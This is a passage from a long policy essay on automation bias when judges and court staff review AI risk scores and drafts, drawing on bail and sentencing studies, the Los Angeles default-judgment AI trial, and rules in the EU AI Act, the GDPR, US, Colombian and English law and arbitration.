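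There is some reason to worry about the decisions that did change. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following the PSA mechanically would have produced more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did alone. A large language model they tried in place of the judge also did worse. So when the judge followed more of the tool's bail recommendations, some defendants may have had to pay because of bad advice, while others may have avoided cash bail because the tool correctly recommended a signature bond. The average can't separate these two groups, and a further analysis did not show that seeing the score made the judge's overrides more accurate.

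Imai and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the PSA made judges' decisions more lenient for women, and stricter for men it rated as risky. Only about a fifth of the defendants were women, so this finding needs confirmation from the full data.

### Judges who depart from the score

Virginia introduced a risk assessment tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the tool but also systematically departed from its recommendations. The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. In an earlier working paper on the reform, they reported that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores received shorter ones, but that judges appeared to use the scores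 less over time.

That decline is evidence against the common fear that judges will rely more and more on a tool as they get used to it. But it doesn't show that the judges were right to use the scores less. If the recommendations they ignored were sound, they came to rely on the scores too little.

Whether judges were right to override the tool depends partly on what sentencing is for. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac suggests always following the tool would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, but slightly increased reoffending. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which may be wrong if judges had spotted dangers the score left out. A judge can also accept the tool's prediction that a young man is likely to reoffend, but override its recommendation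 and give him a short sentence because he is less to blame.

Some departures from the tool's advice are harder to defend. Age, marital status and employment all predicted more lenient sentences than the tool advised, but Black defendants received longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against an out-group may explain the longer sentences. Human oversight requires that judges be able to override the tool, but this power also allows their own prejudices to influence the decision.

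Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied which judges do well when they override an algorithm's bail recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the three researchers used the random assignment of bail cases among 62 judges to compare the judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations. Some judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, the three researchers collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and the advice of a pretrial officer.

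The better judges seem to have picked out the facts that mattered. They were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this did little to predict misconduct. The finding is tentative because it covers only 62 judges, but it suggests that it would be useful to ask of any override what information the judge had that the tool lacked, and whether that information has any predictive value. Counting overrides would not distinguish the two groups of judges.

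### The dispute over automation bias

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" and should calm fears about automation bias among lawyers. They have in mind scholars such as Hannah Ruschemeier, who with Laux treats automation bias as a serious risk that legal rules must address.

A fair amount of evidence supports the review. In one laboratory study that it cites, people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people who received advice predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone, so they must not have followed some good advice. Together with the frequent overrides in Virginia, these results look more like under-reliance than blind trust.

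But these results are averages, and the legal scholars are worried about individual decisions. A tool could mislead a tired judge in one case out of 50 without visibly changing the average bail decision, and the law would still have obligations to the person in that case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that good studies cover only a few tools, almost all in the United States, and that researchers know little about how judges' responses vary with their working conditions. The evidence counts against the claim that judges generally obey risk scores, but it doesn't show that a judge with 100 cases to hear in a morning will notice when a score is wrong.

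Judges may also find the scores easy to disregard. Studies of six common pretrial tools found accuracy between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure, the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to offend than to one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5. A judge who regularly sees such a tool make mistakes has good reason to be cautious about relying on it.

### From scores to drafted reasons

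Findings on bail scores are weak evidence about draft judgments, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi leave document generation out of their review. They chose risk assessment partly because predictions can be checked against later events, whereas the legal correctness of an opinion is much harder to measure.

Disagreeing with a score also takes little work. The Dane County judge could reject the PSA's recommendation by choosing the other kind of bond. But a judge who rejects an AI draft has to write a new one, perhaps the same evening. A judge who is short of time therefore has a reason to accept a draft that doesn't apply to a score.

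In Dane County, judges received the PSA as an extra sheet alongside the police affidavit and the lawyers' arguments, whereas an AI summary often replaces the documents that would reveal its mistakes.

An older study in the review suggests that judges do sometimes rely heavily on advice. Ebbesen and Konečni found in 1975 that judges said they considered many factors when setting bail, but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. As in the PSA trial, agreement doesn't prove reliance, because prosecutors and judges may have weighed the facts alike. Still, it would be risky to assume that judges who resist a statistical score will also resist a recommendation that comes with reasons.

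Readers might over-rely less on an AI tool that makes written claims and shows exactly where in the file to check them than on one that gives a score. Researchers from Stanford and the University of Chicago tested such a tool with help from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County.

### What unaided review misses

The court handles debt collection cases in which a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts, sues the person who owes the money. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond. When a defendant doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour because the claim is uncontested. Nobody is then likely to point out that the claim is too old or that the papers don't show who owns the debt, so the court's own review is usually the only check.

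The court sends its staff as many as 30,000 such requests a year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements. The average file is about 55 pages.

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have barred judgment altogether, such as a claim filed after the legal deadline. In 10% the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected first.

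The researchers sampled one group in the audit from requests for judgment rather than from judgments already granted, which makes it especially informative. The court rejected none of these 92 requests on the grounds that the audit covered, although six had defects that should have barred judgment. (The paper elsewhere gives the group's size as 96.) Six out of 92 is 6.5%, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

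The audit may also contain errors. Law students applied guidelines that the researchers had written with the court's judges and attorneys, and a majority of three students decided each point. The students agreed only moderately on some requirements. But they spent an average of 14 minutes on each case, so four-minute reviews are unlikely to be more reliable.

These failures happened without any AI advice. The court's staff were in effect over-trusting the debt buyer's papers. The comparison with unaided reviewers matters because researchers who counted only the mistakes people made with an AI tool could blame the tool for errors that reviewers were already making.

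### How the Default Assistant works

The researchers' tool, the Default Assistant, goes through the file one requirement at a time. It converts the documents to text and finds the pages that seem most relevant. An LLM, GPT-4.1, then picks out quotations and tables that bear on the requirement. The software searches for each of them in the original file and discards any it can't find. After this check, the LLM writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the quoted passages.

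This sequence makes invented quotations unlikely, which addresses one of the problems in the faulty court orders. The tool can still miss a relevant page or draw the wrong conclusion from a real quotation. Worledge and colleagues chose the design because earlier studies had found that free-form explanations can increase over-reliance, while explanations that let people verify the answer can reduce it.

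### The trial with law students

Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training, which a research attorney from the court helped design. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without the Default Assistant. Each student reviewed 12 real cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case, and decided whether each case met each of seven requirements. The researchers compared the students' answers with those from the audit, using 204 case evaluations in each arm.

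The students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 6.0%. They were also 25.9% faster, taking roughly 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. Their confidence rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, gives a relative gain of 5.6% from 217 evaluations per arm, and the 2026 figures replace it.

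The table shows accuracy for each requirement and how many real defects the students found. The defect counts come from the detection rates that Worledge and colleagues report.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with AI | AI alone | Defects found alone | Defects found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and filing deadline | 78% | 88% | 87% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
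| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | none present | none present |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | none present | none present |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On the five requirements with real defects, students working alone wrongly rejected about 130 items, compared with about 70 for students with the tool. Students with the tool also missed fewer defects, 14 out of 89 instead of 22, so the tool did not simply make them more willing to accept everything.

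Nearly all of that second gain came from one requirement, that the company must not request more than it asked for in its original complaint. On the other four requirements, the two groups found almost the same number of defects. The students with the tool found one fewer defect on the address requirement, which could easily be chance. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the tool reduces false alarms, but much weaker evidence that it helps people catch bad claims.

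Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 law students access to GPT-4 for legal drafting. The students worked much faster, but the quality of their work changed little or not at all. The Default Assistant may have done better on accuracy because each of its answers concerned a specific fact that the student could look up.

### Which AI mistakes the students accepted

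The trial comes closer than the bail study to measuring over-reliance, because the researchers had an answer key and an unaided reviewer for the same case. For every wrong recommendation, they checked whether the student with the tool had accepted it while the student without the tool got the answer right.

The students caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some across the requirements, usually in a handful of cases per requirement. Worledge and colleagues conclude that such over-reliance is hard to eliminate entirely, even with links to the evidence. The tool still improved the students' accuracy overall, because they gained more from correct advice about things they would otherwise have missed than they lost by accepting its mistakes.

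A court can find that trade-off acceptable and still have a problem. If the tool corrects ten mistakes and introduces two, the court makes eight fewer mistakes, but two people lose cases that an unaided reviewer would have decided correctly. If the court knew which requirements produced those two errors, it would know where to ask for a second look.

The numbers here are too small for that. The AI's accuracy suggests it made roughly 100 wrong recommendations out of more than 1,400, and these were spread over seven requirements. Different students also worked with and without the tool, so some of the apparent over-reliance may only reflect differences in how careful they were.

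The students and the tool also seem to have corrected each other's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, students with the tool were slightly more accurate than the tool alone, which would not have happened if they had copied its answers. On the remaining requirement, whether the request matched the complaint, they scored 91% and the tool alone scored 93%. The students may have rejected some correct advice on that requirement, but the evidence for both patterns is statistically weak.

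### How far the results carry over to courts

The trial's students had ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys have about four. With less time, the attorneys might check the citations less often and accept more wrong advice. They might also benefit more from the tool, because they would miss more without it. Attorneys who have handled hundreds of these cases may recognize suspicious recommendations, but they may also have stopped expecting to find problems.

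The students rejected claims more readily than the court did. Eleven of the evaluations involved defects serious enough to bar judgment. Students without AI caught eight of them and students with AI caught nine. The court had caught none of the six such defects in its sample of requests. The two sets of cases were not matched, and people in an experiment probably expect to find errors. But the students also had an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks, and more than twice as much time. A checklist and more time might help the court more than the AI does, and the court could test them separately.

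Two details make the trial's figures less certain. The website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied when time ran out, so some recorded acceptances may not have been decisions. Also, 66 students reviewing 12 cases each would produce 792 evaluations, but the analysis includes only 408, and Worledge and colleagues do not explain the difference.

A single session also can't show what happens after months of mostly correct advice, when people have more reason to stop checking it. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court. To measure over-reliance there, they would need to keep establishing the right answers independently, because they can't assume the court's own decisions are correct.

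The largest gap is in evidence on how judges use drafted text. The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan studied judges who worked with an LLM, but its results mainly concern training. None of the Wisconsin, Virginia and Los Angeles studies gave sitting judges LLM advice that the researchers knew to be wrong. An experiment could do this by giving some judges a case file with a draft containing deliberate errors, and others the same file without a draft. If more of the judges with the draft reached the wrong result, the researchers could attribute the difference to the draft, which they could not do from data on how often judges agree with AI.

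## What the law requires of a human decision maker in court

Legislators and judges wrote most of the rules on human review of AI without evidence on how judges handle a faulty AI draft. The rules generally require a person to decide the case. They differ on whether AI may help form the reasons for the decision, and hardly any specify how much checking is enough. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, but its main duties for courts do not apply until December 2027.

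### Which court tools count as high-risk

The preamble to the AI Act states that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a human activity. The legal duties come from the Act's articles on "high-risk" systems, not from the preamble. Annex III lists these systems by use. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

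The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, sort common court tools roughly as follows.

| What the tool does | Position in the draft |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a hearing | Not high-risk |
| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Not high-risk |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence | Not high-risk |
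| Assigns cases by workload, or anonymises judgments | Not high-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | On the list, but can be exempt |
| Suggests precedents after analysing the facts of the case | High-risk |
| Drafts a judgment, its reasons or a payment order | High-risk |

For the Commission, whether a tool is high-risk depends on whether it only finds material or also interprets it. A search tool that returns every ruling containing "age discrimination" is not high-risk, but it would be high-risk if it read the sales manager's claim and suggested which rulings govern it. The Default Assistant from the Los Angeles trial would very probably be high-risk in the EU, because it recommends whether a claim meets each legal requirement.

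In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the European Commission treats a timeline as a way of organising evidence without evaluating it. This is hard to defend, because the tool has to select which events to include and which date to use when two documents disagree. If it put the "fresh blood" remark in the wrong place in the timeline, the error could decide the sales manager's case, yet none of the high-risk duties would apply to the tool. The position may still change. The Commission notes in the general part of the draft that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

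Point 8(a) also does not cover AI that the parties' lawyers use. In an EU country, the high-risk duties would therefore not apply to a lawyer's AI tool for drafting proposed orders, like the one in the Georgia murder case, even if the judge signed its text unchanged. The rule can cover court-appointed experts when they work on the court's instructions, but it does not cover experts whom a party hires.

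The rules also leave a gap for general chatbots. Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which its provider defines, and under the draft the circumstances in which a judge uses it are not decisive. A company that sells judgment-drafting software to courts clearly has a high-risk product, but the maker of a general chatbot can say it never intended judges to decide cases with it. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. That might apply to a court that sets up a chatbot for drafting judgments. It is much less clear that it applies to one judge who pastes a case file into a free website, which may be the more common situation, judging by the Brazilian survey.

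### The exemption for preparatory work

Article 6(3) can exempt a listed tool from the high-risk duties if it is intended for one of four limited roles: performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of work a person has already completed, detecting patterns in past decisions, or doing preparatory work for an assessment. A pattern-detecting tool must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.

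The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. A tool that refers an official to the relevant legislation may count as preparatory because it supplies general information, but a tool that makes a recommendation on the particular case does not. Software that flags contradictions in a finished judgment may count as improving completed work, provided it doesn't offer a materially different result.

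Deciding first, as Judge Rodriguez does, would probably not exempt a drafting tool. The tool would still generate the reasons for the judge's result, which the draft lists as a high-risk use. A provider also can't avoid the duties by dividing a product into modules. If one module groups the facts, another finds similar cases and a third suggests text for the ruling, the Commission assesses all three together.

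The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their behaviour or reliability. A bail score does this, so a risk assessment tool on the high-risk list would stay on it even if the judge relied on the tool only slightly.

In the Commission's view, a provider also can't reclassify a high-risk system as low-risk merely by requiring a person to check it. The law requires that check because the system is high-risk.

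Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in the exemption because the provider decides for itself whether it applies, and no authority checks the decision in advance. A reviewer might over-rely on an exempt tool just as easily, but the provider would have no duty to address automation bias. They suggest requiring providers to consider that bias before claiming the exemption. The Commission's narrow reading reduces the problem, but a provider still needs no evidence about how people respond to its tool. It must document its assessment and register the system, and national authorities can request the assessment.

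### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk AI were due to apply to courts from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include judicial ones, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the judicial entry in Annex III, the four exemption conditions, or Articles 14 and 26.

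Many courts will have longer than that. The Act covers a system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a court buys a drafting tool in early 2027 and its design stays the same, the court might have no high-risk duties for that tool until August 2030. If the provider replaces the underlying LLM in 2028, the court will need to know whether that was a significant change, because if it was, the court's duties could start two years earlier.

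### What the provider must build

Article 14 is mainly about design. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
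- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely.

For a drafting tool, this could mean linking each factual statement to the page that supports it, warning the judge that the tool performs badly on foreign law, and letting the judge discard the draft without giving the software a reason. These are examples, since the Act doesn't prescribe particular features. Article 14 also requires two people to verify a result separately, but only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database, so the requirement doesn't apply to judgments.

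According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, providers must take measures that make this bias less likely. Providers could instead treat the article as a duty to display a notice, such as a line at the top of every draft reading "AI output may be wrong, please check". That would arguably enable the judge to be aware of the bias, but the judge would probably stop noticing the line within a week.

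### What the court must do

Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, usually the court or the body that runs it. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The deployer must tell people if the court uses a high-risk system to help decide their cases.

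The word "support" is probably the most useful one for an overworked judge. A court that gives a judge a drafting tool and then doubles the judge's caseload has supplied authority and perhaps training, but would struggle to show that it has supplied support. This is an argument, not an established rule, because the Act sets no minimum time per case.

Article 27 also requires a public body to assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, including how human oversight will work. The Omnibus allows the body to reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment, but an assessment of whether personal data is secure doesn't show whether a judge has time to read the file.

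Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and added that nobody has to guarantee any particular level in any individual. A court can now comply by offering suitable training, even if some judges learn little from it. This change does not affect Article 26. Once that article applies, the people overseeing high-risk systems must have the necessary competence, so attending a course will not be enough if they still can't do the job.

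### Who can enforce the Act

Each EU country must appoint an authority to supervise high-risk AI in the justice system. Under Article 74, this must be the data protection authority or a similarly independent body, and its work must not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. The authority could presumably examine whether a court administration had trained its overseers and kept its logs. If the judge had trusted a bad draft, the sales manager would have to appeal, because the authority could not reopen her case.

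Fines for breaching Article 14 or 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether, and how much, public authorities can be fined. In some countries, a court that ignores Article 26 may therefore be ordered to comply but not fined.

Because automation bias is hard to prove from a single ruling, Laux and Ruschemeier expect psychologists to testify about the conditions of review instead, using records such as when reviewers made their decisions. If the logs showed that a judge had opened and signed 40 ten-page drafts in an hour, an average of 90 seconds each, no expert could tell which rulings were wrong, but it would be fairly easy to conclude that the review was not effective.

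### The wrong person for the job?

The Act requires the provider to make people aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, training, accountability, the complexity of the task and the design of the interface among its likely causes. The provider controls only the interface and the instructions, while the court controls nearly everything else. Yet Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers such as courts, doesn't mention automation bias.

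Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts and other deployers nevertheless have a duty to address over-reliance, because "competence" and "training" in Article 26 should take their meaning from Article 14. This reading is plausible, but no court has to accept it. They also want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the required measures change with the evidence. But they warn against overcorrection. A provider worried about liability might fill its drafts with so many doubts that judges start rejecting correct ones.

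*Judges-in-the-loop?* raises the separate question of whether the judge deciding the case should be the overseer at all. After examining judges' professional duties, skills, motivations and biases, Banks concludes that overseeing high-risk decision support systems is too big a task for these judges alone. She proposes involving judges differently, which she thinks would protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

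Arithmetic supports her conclusion. Suppose a tool miscalculates the filing deadline in 1% of claims. A judge who handles 60 such claims a year will see the error less than once a year on average, and will probably take it for an isolated slip. A court that handles 6,000 will have about 60 errors a year. Only someone who reviews many judges' cases can see the pattern, ask the provider to fix the tool and find the earlier rulings the error affected.

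A defender of judicial oversight could reply that only the judge has heard the witnesses and has the authority to decide, and that officials who supervise how judges use AI might influence their rulings. These are good reasons to keep the judge responsible for each case, but they don't justify making the judge monitor the system too, and Article 26 allows a court to divide these tasks among several people.

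### When a human's part is too slight to count

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for consent, some contracts, and decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

Since a December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice, it has been risky for a court to assume that a judge's signature takes it outside Article 22. The case was about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case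 had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a body could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make an automated decision under the GDPR. The AI Act regulates how the provider designs the system and how the deployer organises oversight, while the SCHUFA test depends on the whole process and how strongly the output determined the result. If a trained judge has full authority to reject AI drafts but never uses it, the judge's decisions could still count as automated under that test.

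European data protection authorities take a similar view in their guidelines on automated decisions. A person's involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Britain put this idea into law in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it.

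Neither test specifies a number, and agreement rates alone can't provide one. A judge may agree with a tool without having seen its output, as often happened in the Wisconsin bail trial. Better evidence would be what the judge read before deciding and what happened when the tool was wrong.

Article 22 of the GDPR will probably matter less in court than in banking, because a judge who hears argument and writes reasons is plainly involved in the decision. The riskier cases are uncontested ones, such as a payment order that software prepares and a judge or court officer signs in seconds. In criminal cases, a separate directive on police and criminal justice data generally applies instead.

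Enforcement has the same limit as under the AI Act. Data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a litigant must normally rely on an appeal or another judicial remedy. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation when the Omnibus entered into force in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

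### Loomis and the score that may not decide

American courts have mostly approached the question through the defendant's right to a fair process. The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, a risk assessment tool called COMPAS rated him high risk on all its measures of reoffending. The judge referred to that rating when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

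Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret. He also objected that the tool used his sex as a factor and that it described groups of offenders rather than him. The court rejected his appeal but restricted how judges may use the tool. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the determining factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

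The court required written warnings in the report that the judge reads before sentencing. These warnings must state, among other things, that the method is secret, that no study had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns that it rates minority offenders unfairly.

The requirement of independent reasons is weaker than it appears, because a judge can nearly always find other reasons for a sentence that the score in fact determined. Almost every sentencing file contains a serious offence or a criminal record. Research on anchoring suggests that the judge might not even know that the score had determined the sentence. In Loomis's case, the trial judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The Fifth Circuit was much less willing to accept Judge Wingate's assurance about his invented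 citations. The difference is understandable, because the *Loomis* record contained real facts that could support the sentence, but in both cases the only direct evidence of the judge's thinking was his own account.

Defendants enforce the *Loomis* rules by appealing, so the rules are more useful to a defendant whose judge openly relied on the score than to one whose judge relied on it just as heavily without mentioning it. The decision binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

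### Colombia's ruling on a judge who used ChatGPT

Colombia's Constitutional Court directly considered a judge's use of an LLM in judgment T-323 of 2024. A family had asked a health insurer to waive fees for the treatment of a child with autism. In January 2023, an appeal judge in Cartagena ruled for the child. His ruling included several questions he had asked ChatGPT, along with its answers. One question was whether an autistic child is exempt from fees for therapy.

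The Constitutional Court found no violation of the right to due process because the AI had not replaced the judge. He had relied on legislation and earlier case law, and had used ChatGPT after reaching and justifying his decision. The Court might have ruled differently if he had consulted ChatGPT first, although his written ruling could have looked the same.

Under the court's rules for future cases, judges may use generative AI for administrative work and for correcting or summarising texts, provided they review the results, because summaries can introduce bias. They may not use it to interpret the facts, evaluate the evidence or resolve the case. They must also be open about using it, check what it produces and protect personal data. The court told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, and the council did so in December 2024.

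A party who believes that AI replaced the judge can bring a constitutional claim for a breach of due process. This is a stronger remedy than a complaint about broken guidelines, but the party must know that the judge used AI. The Cartagena ruling came to the court's attention because the judge had included the exchange with the AI in the ruling.

### English judicial review

English courts use judicial review to examine whether a public body acted lawfully. It also covers tribunals and lower courts, though usually only when no appeal is available, and it does not apply to the High Court or the courts above it. Two of its doctrines describe over-reliance on AI rather well, although judges developed both long before LLMs existed.

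A public body with a discretion must not *fetter* it, which means applying a rule so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords held that the ministry could have such a rule, as long as it remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By analogy, a tribunal could probably take account of an AI recommendation in every case, but it would act unlawfully if it treated the recommendation as final and refused to consider an argument that the recommendation didn't cover.

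The other doctrine is the duty to inquire. In *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976), Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. A tribunal judge who read only an AI summary of a disability claim, and not the medical reports, could be challenged for breaching this duty.

Under this duty, the decision-maker chooses how far to inquire, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable decision-maker could have thought the inquiry sufficient. The claimant would therefore have to show more than a mistake in the summary. The claimant's case would be considerably stronger if the summary had warned that some documents were unreadable, or if the other side had pointed out the omission and the judge had still not looked.

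In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the police had used facial recognition cameras without finding out whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. They pointed out that an officer always checked a match before acting on it. The English Court of Appeal held that this check did not satisfy their duty to consider equality, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify faces. That duty does not apply to judges when they decide cases, but it does apply to the government department that buys software for the courts.

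### Guidance that bars AI from the reasons, and guidance that permits it

Official guidance sets out more directly what judges may do. The guidelines that the Supreme Court of New South Wales, Australia, published in November 2024 are among the strictest. Under these guidelines, judges should not use generative AI to formulate reasons for judgment, to assess or analyse evidence in preparation for those reasons, or to edit or proofread a judgment. They should not submit any part of a draft judgment to it. Judges may use it for secondary legal research if they know its limits and verify the results, and staff who use it for research must tell their judge.

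The October 2025 guidance for judges in England and Wales is more permissive. Judges may use AI to summarise long texts and for administrative work. The guidance advises against using it for legal analysis or to research law that the judge can't verify independently, but it does not ban AI help with a judgment outright. Judges remain personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name, and they generally do not have to disclose how they prepared it.

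In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), the tax judge Christopher McNall nevertheless explained that he had used an AI tool to summarise documents in a dispute about disclosure, which he was deciding on paper. He had checked the summaries and had not used the tool for legal research, and he wrote that he was the decision-maker and responsible for the text. The New South Wales guidelines would probably have prohibited this, at least if the summaries covered evidence on which he based his reasons.

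In December 2025, UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for courts worldwide, which are binding only if a country or court adopts them. Under the guidelines, AI may assist judges but not replace their judgment, and judges should verify what it produces. Recommendations for the institutions that run courts include assessing a system's effects before adopting it, auditing it and training its users. These are useful because a judge can't personally audit the software.

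Colombia's position lies between those of New South Wales and England. Its judges may have AI summarise a text or correct their prose, which New South Wales forbids for draft judgments, but they may not have it interpret facts or resolve the case. The EU is more permissive. Nothing in the AI Act prevents a court from using AI to draft reasons, provided the use complies with the Act's duties for high-risk systems once they apply. Software that only polishes a judgment the judge has already completed may be exempt from those duties.

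One advantage of the strict approach is that a judge who never sees an AI draft can't anchor on it, and doesn't have to stay alert through 50 good drafts to catch the next bad one. The ban also keeps judges writing their own reasons, and in writing them judges sometimes discover that they can't justify their first view. There is little evidence on judges reviewing AI-drafted reasons, so New South Wales has a reasonable case for waiting.

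But AI can still influence a judgment when judges are banned from using it in their reasons. A judge in Sydney may still receive AI-written submissions from the lawyers, or rely on a research memo that an associate prepared with AI. If the memo leaves out the main authority against the winning side, the judge can write the whole judgment alone and still reach the wrong result. Judges may also use AI despite a ban and conceal it, as Maranhão's survey in Brazil suggests.

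The permissive approach depends entirely on human review, and the reliability of that review is in doubt. Personal responsibility gives English judges a reason to check AI output, but not the time or a method for doing so. Judges generally do not have to disclose their use of AI, so the losing party may have no reason to suspect that an AI summary shaped the ruling.

Both kinds of guidance are hard for litigants to enforce. Breaking the guidance does not make a judgment invalid. The losing party has to appeal and show an ordinary legal error, such as inadequate reasons, a finding without evidence or, in some cases, reasons that the judge copied without independent thought. Serious misconduct can also lead to a disciplinary complaint. Discipline may deter other judges, but it does not change the outcome of the case.

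## What human decision-making requires in arbitration

A party who loses in court because the judge trusted a faulty AI draft can usually appeal. In arbitration, the losing party can almost never appeal on the merits, because the parties have agreed to accept the decision even if it is wrong. A court may set an award aside if the arbitrators reached it unfairly or had no power to make it, but it will rarely correct their view of the facts or the law. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that an arbitrator's reading of a contract stands "however good, bad, or ugly". English law allows appeals on points of law within narrow limits, but the parties can exclude them.

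An arbitrator is often the last person to check the facts. If the sales manager's contract had sent her age discrimination claim to arbitration, and the arbitrator had believed an AI chronology that wrongly put the "fresh blood" remark after her dismissal, she would probably have lost for good.

### The duty not to delegate

The parties usually get a say in who decides, in return for giving up an appeal. They choose arbitrators for expertise, reputation, cultural background and earlier decisions, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration*. Two companies arguing over a collapsed tunnel may want an engineer who has built tunnels. If they appoint one, she can't pass the decision to a colleague, however able, because they chose her.

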